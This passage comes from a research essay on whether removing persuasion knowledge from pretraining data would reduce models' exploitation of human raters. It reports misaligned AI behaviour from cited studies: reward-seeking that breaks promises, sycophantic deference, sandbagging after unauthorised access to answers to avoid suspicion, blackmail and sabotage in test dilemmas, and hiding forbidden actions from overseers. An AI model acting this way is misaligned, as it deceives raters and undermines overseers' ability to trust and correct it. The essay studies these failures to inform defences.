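A model can learn from ratings which features of an answer raters prefer without knowing why they prefer them. If raters choose the firmer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, the difference from an even split reaches two standard errors after about 100 comparisons, which statisticians usually treat as good evidence. Developers collect far more comparisons than that, and a reward model fitted to them will score firm answers higher even if the word "overconfidence" never appeared in either model's training data.

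Training can teach a model to defer to people even when the reward doesn't measure deference. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, and they varied how often the suggestion was right. They measured deference by how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the person suggested it than when the person suggested a different wrong answer.

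When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test after only 100 training steps and 12,800 replies. This is probably because copying a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, and the model was too weak at arithmetic to do much better by itself.

The experiment had no human raters, and pretraining may already have taught the model to give some weight to other people's suggestions. But the experiment shows how easily training can strengthen such a habit when the habit helps the model score well. Feedback from raters who like agreement would reward it directly. Feedback could also strengthen the other simple habits described earlier, such as writing programs that pass two tests or treating users differently if they like red, as long as the model tries them and is rewarded.

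A model could learn from ratings that a false deadline gets approval and still be unable to explain how scarcity persuades people. It would then fail exam questions about persuasion, so the filter would seem to have worked, even though the model exploited raters just as often as one trained on unfiltered data.

### Learning to satisfy the grader

Models may also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and providing it. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a reward model or a program that runs tests. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this strategy in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. The researchers work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

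The researchers trained two copies of each version on about 20 million tokens of invented memos, news articles and other documents. The documents for one copy stated that the grader rewards completing the task and that OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, while those for the other stated the opposite. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that required choosing between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

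| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewards completion | Broke it after reading that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues gave the leaders the opposite preference because a model that only learns what the grader likes may assume that everyone else likes it too, and adopt it to be helpful. The documents described a conflict, so the models had to take a side. In coding tests on matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use, the models also sided more with the grader as training went on. Their choices changed much less when the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader. Another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, sided with the grader much more after training that rewarded it for cheating on tests, with the average effect rising from 33 to 86 percentage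 points.

This result gives the removal proposal some support. The two late copies of o3 differed only in what they had read, yet one broke its promise far more often, so a model's behaviour can depend heavily on what it has learned from text about its grader. However, the documents stated the grader's preferences directly. A model in feedback training can infer those preferences from the rewards, and if the training also makes it more inclined to act on them, removing psychology from the pretraining data wouldn't solve the problem.

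Reinforcement learning may not make every model side with its graders. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the o3 result in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The study was a course project that covered a single model family, so it doesn't refute the result for o3.

The variety of the training tasks may be part of the explanation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Every task can reinforce a strategy that works everywhere, but only a few reinforce a specialised one.

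*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model, in which more varied training can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. The boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold reduction in the starting probability requires the variety of training to grow by a roughly constant factor.

If this is also true of rater exploitation, removal would work best against specialised techniques. Opening with a high number helps in a negotiation but does little for an answer about chemistry, so feedback from varied conversations would only occasionally reinforce it. A confident tone and agreement with the user can help in almost any conversation, so training would strengthen those habits fastest. A filter for persuasion techniques is also least likely to remove them.

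### Knowledge from prompts, searches and reasoning

A model can use knowledge that isn't in its parameters. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that someone can put the missing knowledge in the prompt, and that this would work even if the model had never trained on it. They compare basic facts to axioms and the concepts built from them to theorems. In their example, a tiger is a big striped cat. Developers could remove every mention of tigers, but they would have to keep "big" and "striped" because the model needs both to understand zebras. A user could then define a tiger in one sentence, and the model could reason about tigers again.

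The misleading answer about the lease follows in this way from three premises: busy readers check the clause in front of them, an accurate quotation reassures them, and they tend to stop once a check succeeds. All three could appear in ordinary advice on reading contracts, and developers couldn't remove them without making the model a worse adviser.

Shumailov and colleagues offered an argument rather than an experiment, but later results partly support it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use biological facts that appeared in the prompt. But Sondej and colleagues found that showing their models examples of forgotten answers restored very little. The two results are compatible because those examples didn't necessarily contain the fact the model needed. A page that explains a sales technique would probably be more useful to a filtered model than a few sample advertisements.

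A model could encounter this knowledge during feedback training even if no one tries to defeat the filter. A user might paste in a marketing plan and ask for comments, or a model with access to a search engine might open a guide to writing persuasive reports. Developers could also filter the search results and training prompts. Shumailov and colleagues think any removal would need such filtering to remain effective, but they expect it to be imperfect because whether a request is harmful depends on its context.

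Knowledge in a prompt normally disappears when the conversation ends, but feedback training could make its effects last. If a model uses a technique from a pasted document and the rater approves, training makes that kind of reply more likely, even in conversations without the document. One such reply would change little, but the model could come to use a technique regularly if it appeared in many training prompts.

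A model might also work out a technique by reasoning about its overseers. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task, but submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It needed only the idea that people distrust results that are too good, not a named persuasion technique. Since the model had ordinary pretraining, we can't tell from this case whether a filtered model would have thought of it.

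Roger hoped that a model that had to derive such ideas would write out its reasoning where a monitor could read it. The Mythos case fits that hope, but another Anthropic finding, also cited by Højmark and colleagues, is less encouraging. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Christiano's objection that capable systems will work out what developers hide from them therefore applies even when developers read the model's reasoning.

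### Prevention, delay and redirection

Removal is most likely to prevent an exploit that earns the model no reward unless all its parts are present. The full combination would also have to be rare enough for training to miss it, or its advantage would have to be small compared with the penalty. An elaborate deception over several messages might meet these conditions, but flattery wouldn't.

Removal could also have a lasting effect where raters like an honest reply and a manipulative one equally, because the rewards then favour neither. If training penalises moving away from the starting model, the ideal trained model keeps its original odds between the two replies. Without that penalty, training in Geodesic's simulations tends to favour whichever reply was more likely at first. This may be why the differences in *Alignment Pretraining* partly survived later training, which was not designed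 to reward the behaviour under study. But rater exploitation is mostly a problem when raters prefer the worse answer, and this effect doesn't apply there.

Removal would probably only delay exploits that earn more reward and that the model can learn in small steps. A delay can still help if training ends before the exploit becomes common, or if developers keep testing the model against correct answers and stop when approval rises but accuracy doesn't. It helps less if developers train until the reward stops improving, because that gives the model time to learn the exploit.

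If raters have several weaknesses, removal may mainly change which one the model exploits. Suppose a persuasive trick and simple agreement each start at 1% of replies and each have an advantage of 5β over honest answers. After ideal training, each makes up about 38% of replies, for a total of 75%. If removal first makes the trick a hundred times rarer, its final share falls to 0.6%, but agreement's share rises to 60%. Total exploitation falls only from 75% to 60%, and a developer who tested only for the trick would think the removal had almost completely succeeded.

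## Would a narrower change to the training data work better?

Removing all persuasion knowledge would take much of the ordinary writing out of the training data, so developers might prefer a narrower change. They could remove only guides to manipulation or text about raters, add text in which AI systems behave well, or reserve the knowledge for a version of the model that only vetted users can access. Adding text has the best evidence, but none of the experiments measured whether models exploit raters.

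### Removing only the most relevant text

A narrower filter could remove explicit guides to manipulation, such as scripts for making a partner feel guilty or instructions for running a confidence trick, and leave speeches, novels and most psychology in the training data. A classifier can find these guides more easily than it can find advertisements, because guides usually name their techniques. But the filter would prevent almost none of the exploitation that researchers have observed, since models didn't need guides to agree with users or write programs that pass two simple tests. It would do more to hinder users who want help with a scam than to reduce the exploitation of raters.

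Text about raters is more directly relevant to the problem. Some organisations publish their instructions to annotators, and researchers publish studies of what raters and reward models get wrong. The study by Wen and colleagues, which describes how raters check programs, would be an obvious candidate for removal. These texts are fairly recent, appear mostly in machine learning papers and dataset documentation, and use terms such as "reward model" and "preference data". A word list like the one in *Deep Ignorance* might find most of them, though it would miss a newspaper column complaining that chatbots flatter people.

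There seems to be no published test of such a filter. Rathi and Radford propose a similar one, which would remove text about alignment and evaluation, including descriptions of honeypots (staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave) and of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. They expect their results from medicine to extend to this material. But a model can't easily learn from rewards whether someone is reading its reasoning, whereas it can learn something about what raters like from every reward. Filtering is better suited to withholding information that the model can't easily learn during training.

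Reading about raters could still give a model a head start. Højmark and colleagues changed how often o3 broke a promise by training it on documents about what its grader rewards. Suppose that removing text about raters halves the share of replies that use some exploit when feedback training begins. If each training step then makes the exploit 10% more common, the filter delays it by

ln 2 / ln 1.1 ≈ 7 steps

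The filter would also make the model less useful to developers, who might want its help writing better instructions for annotators or checking a reward model for a bias towards long answers. And because the papers that describe raters' weaknesses usually also explain that exploiting them is a fault, the filter would remove those explanations too.

Researchers could test the idea more easily by adding text than by removing it. They could train one copy of a small model on documents that accurately describe its raters' weaknesses and another on unrelated documents, then give both the same feedback training. If the first copy didn't exploit the raters sooner or more often than the second, removing the much sparser information on the web would probably not help.

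### Changing what the text says about AI

Much of the writing about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes systems that deceive people or seek power. A model that has learned to predict such text may behave similarly when its prompt identifies it as an AI assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues at Geodesic tested this with four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens that included longer and higher-quality documents.

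One model received the text unchanged. For another, the researchers used a list of keywords to remove most discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent machines, such as HAL 9000. This took out about 9% of the web text, which they replaced by repeating some of the remaining text. The other two models received the unfiltered text plus invented articles, stories and textbook chapters, which added about 1% to the total. In one set of these documents, AI systems facing a difficult choice behaved badly, and in the other they behaved well. The documents also explained why the AI rejected the alternative.

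The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, which came from articles and podcasts, but not those in the other 1,503, which came from a textbook. The table shows how often each model, before any later training, chose the misaligned action, the one that goes against what developers want.

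| Text about AI | Questions the documents covered | Questions they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more, including on the textbook questions. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the good examples show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it. The filtered model's training data contained almost no examples of an AI in that situation.

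All four models then had the same later training, on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model with bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one, although it had done worse before this training. The researchers think that seeing the bad behaviour early may have made it easier to correct, which would fit the earlier results with text from 4chan.

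Adding text has practical advantages over filtering. When the researchers added good examples only in an extra stage at the end of pretraining, the model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after later training, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout. Developers could therefore try several sets of documents without pretraining a new model for each. Adding the examples also lowered average scores on seven general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

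Some of the questions were about sycophancy, but choosing between two described actions is a long way from answering a hurried rater honestly. The later training also didn't reward misaligned choices, as raters might. The good examples reduced the odds of the misaligned choice by a factor of

(0.45 / 0.55) / (0.09 / 0.91) ≈ 8.3

In ideal feedback training with a penalty of strength β, a reward advantage of β × ln 8.3, or about 2.1β, would cancel this. If β is 0.1 and the rewards come from a Bradley–Terry reward model, raters would only have to prefer the misaligned reply about 55% of the time. This estimate is rough because it treats choices on a test as if they were replies in feedback training. But another of the researchers' results suggests that the benefit is fragile. The good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour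 begins to misbehave more widely.

To discourage rater exploitation, developers could write training documents in which an AI sees that a rater is about to approve a wrong answer and corrects the mistake. In the lease example, the AI would point to the annex even though the rater was satisfied with clause 14. Such documents might make honest answers more common at the start of feedback training, but raters would still have to reward those answers.

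### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Anthropic on a related problem. In fictional dilemmas, older Claude models sometimes blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime to reach a goal. The researchers concluded that safety training, mostly ordinary chats, didn't cover such situations, so the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude.

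Training the model on about 10,000 examples of similar dilemmas in which the AI resisted the temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also contained careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more such examples it fell to about 1%. But these models did not improve on broader automated audits, which suggests they had mostly learned to handle one kind of test.

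The researchers got an equally low rate of misbehaviour, and better audit results, from 3 million tokens of conversations in which the user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. The largest set of similar dilemmas was about 28 times as large. Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why. Without this, the rate was 19%.

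Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI characters act well and explain their decisions. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. The researchers write that they "do not claim (or believe)" their methods would make a model less likely to learn to exploit flawed rewards in training that encourages it, and training on feedback from raters who approve wrong answers does encourage it.

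It is also unclear how widely such lessons apply. Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, even though Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every model released since Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching reasons generalised better than teaching examples, but both methods may still generalise less well than developers need.

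The evidence on sycophancy is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods also reduced these failures on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and in larger models. This matters for rater exploitation because agreeing with users is one of the habits a persuasion filter is least likely to affect. But these methods change a model after pretraining, and Anthropic notes that the researchers didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

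### Keeping a version for vetted users

A bank's fraud team needs a model that knows how swindlers work, but a company whose chatbot answers questions about deliveries does not. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that only verified users should receive answers that could serve either good or harmful purposes. Applied to persuasion, this would mean a general version of a model without knowledge of persuasion and manipulation, and a version with it for people who investigate fraud or study manipulation.

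Roland and colleagues say that training two leading models separately would be prohibitively expensive. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could train one filtered model for the public and then teach a copy the missing material, which they expect to be reasonably efficient. Roland and colleagues designed modules that would let a developer include or leave out each of four subjects, giving 16 versions from one training run. Selective gradient masking could similarly provide one version with the reserved part of the network and one without it. Anthropic has not used the modules in any released Claude model, and it says that the experiments measured how well models predict text, not how well they perform real tasks.

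This arrangement makes most sense as a defence against misuse. *Position* (2026), a paper on how controlling what models can do differs from aligning them, defines capability control as setting hard limits that hold even when a user tries to get around them. Such limits can stop a swindler from getting help with a scam, and identity checks let the fraud team keep the same ability. But in rater exploitation, no user asks the model to manipulate anyone, and most raters would pass any check of their identity and intentions.

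Both versions would also need feedback training. The general version would benefit from the filtering no more than any other filtered model. The vetted version would still know about persuasion and manipulation, and feedback training would give it an incentive to use that knowledge on its raters. A fraud investigator using the vetted version might therefore get wrong answers that are more convincing than those an ordinary user gets.

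Some of the people who most need the knowledge would have access only to the general version. Someone who receives a suspicious request for money would probably ask an ordinary chatbot about it rather than apply for special access. The developer could have the chatbot pass suspicious messages to the vetted version and return only a warning, but the chatbot would first have to recognise that a message was suspicious.

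To reduce rater exploitation, it would make more sense to vary access over time. Developers could switch off a persuasion module during feedback training and switch it on again before release. The model would then lack some of the knowledge while raters were shaping its habits, but have it when a user needed help dealing with a scam. There seems to be no published test of this, and Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to train a model with such modules to follow instructions. The model could also still learn to agree with raters or sound confident while the module was off, and might use the restored knowledge to do both more convincingly after release.
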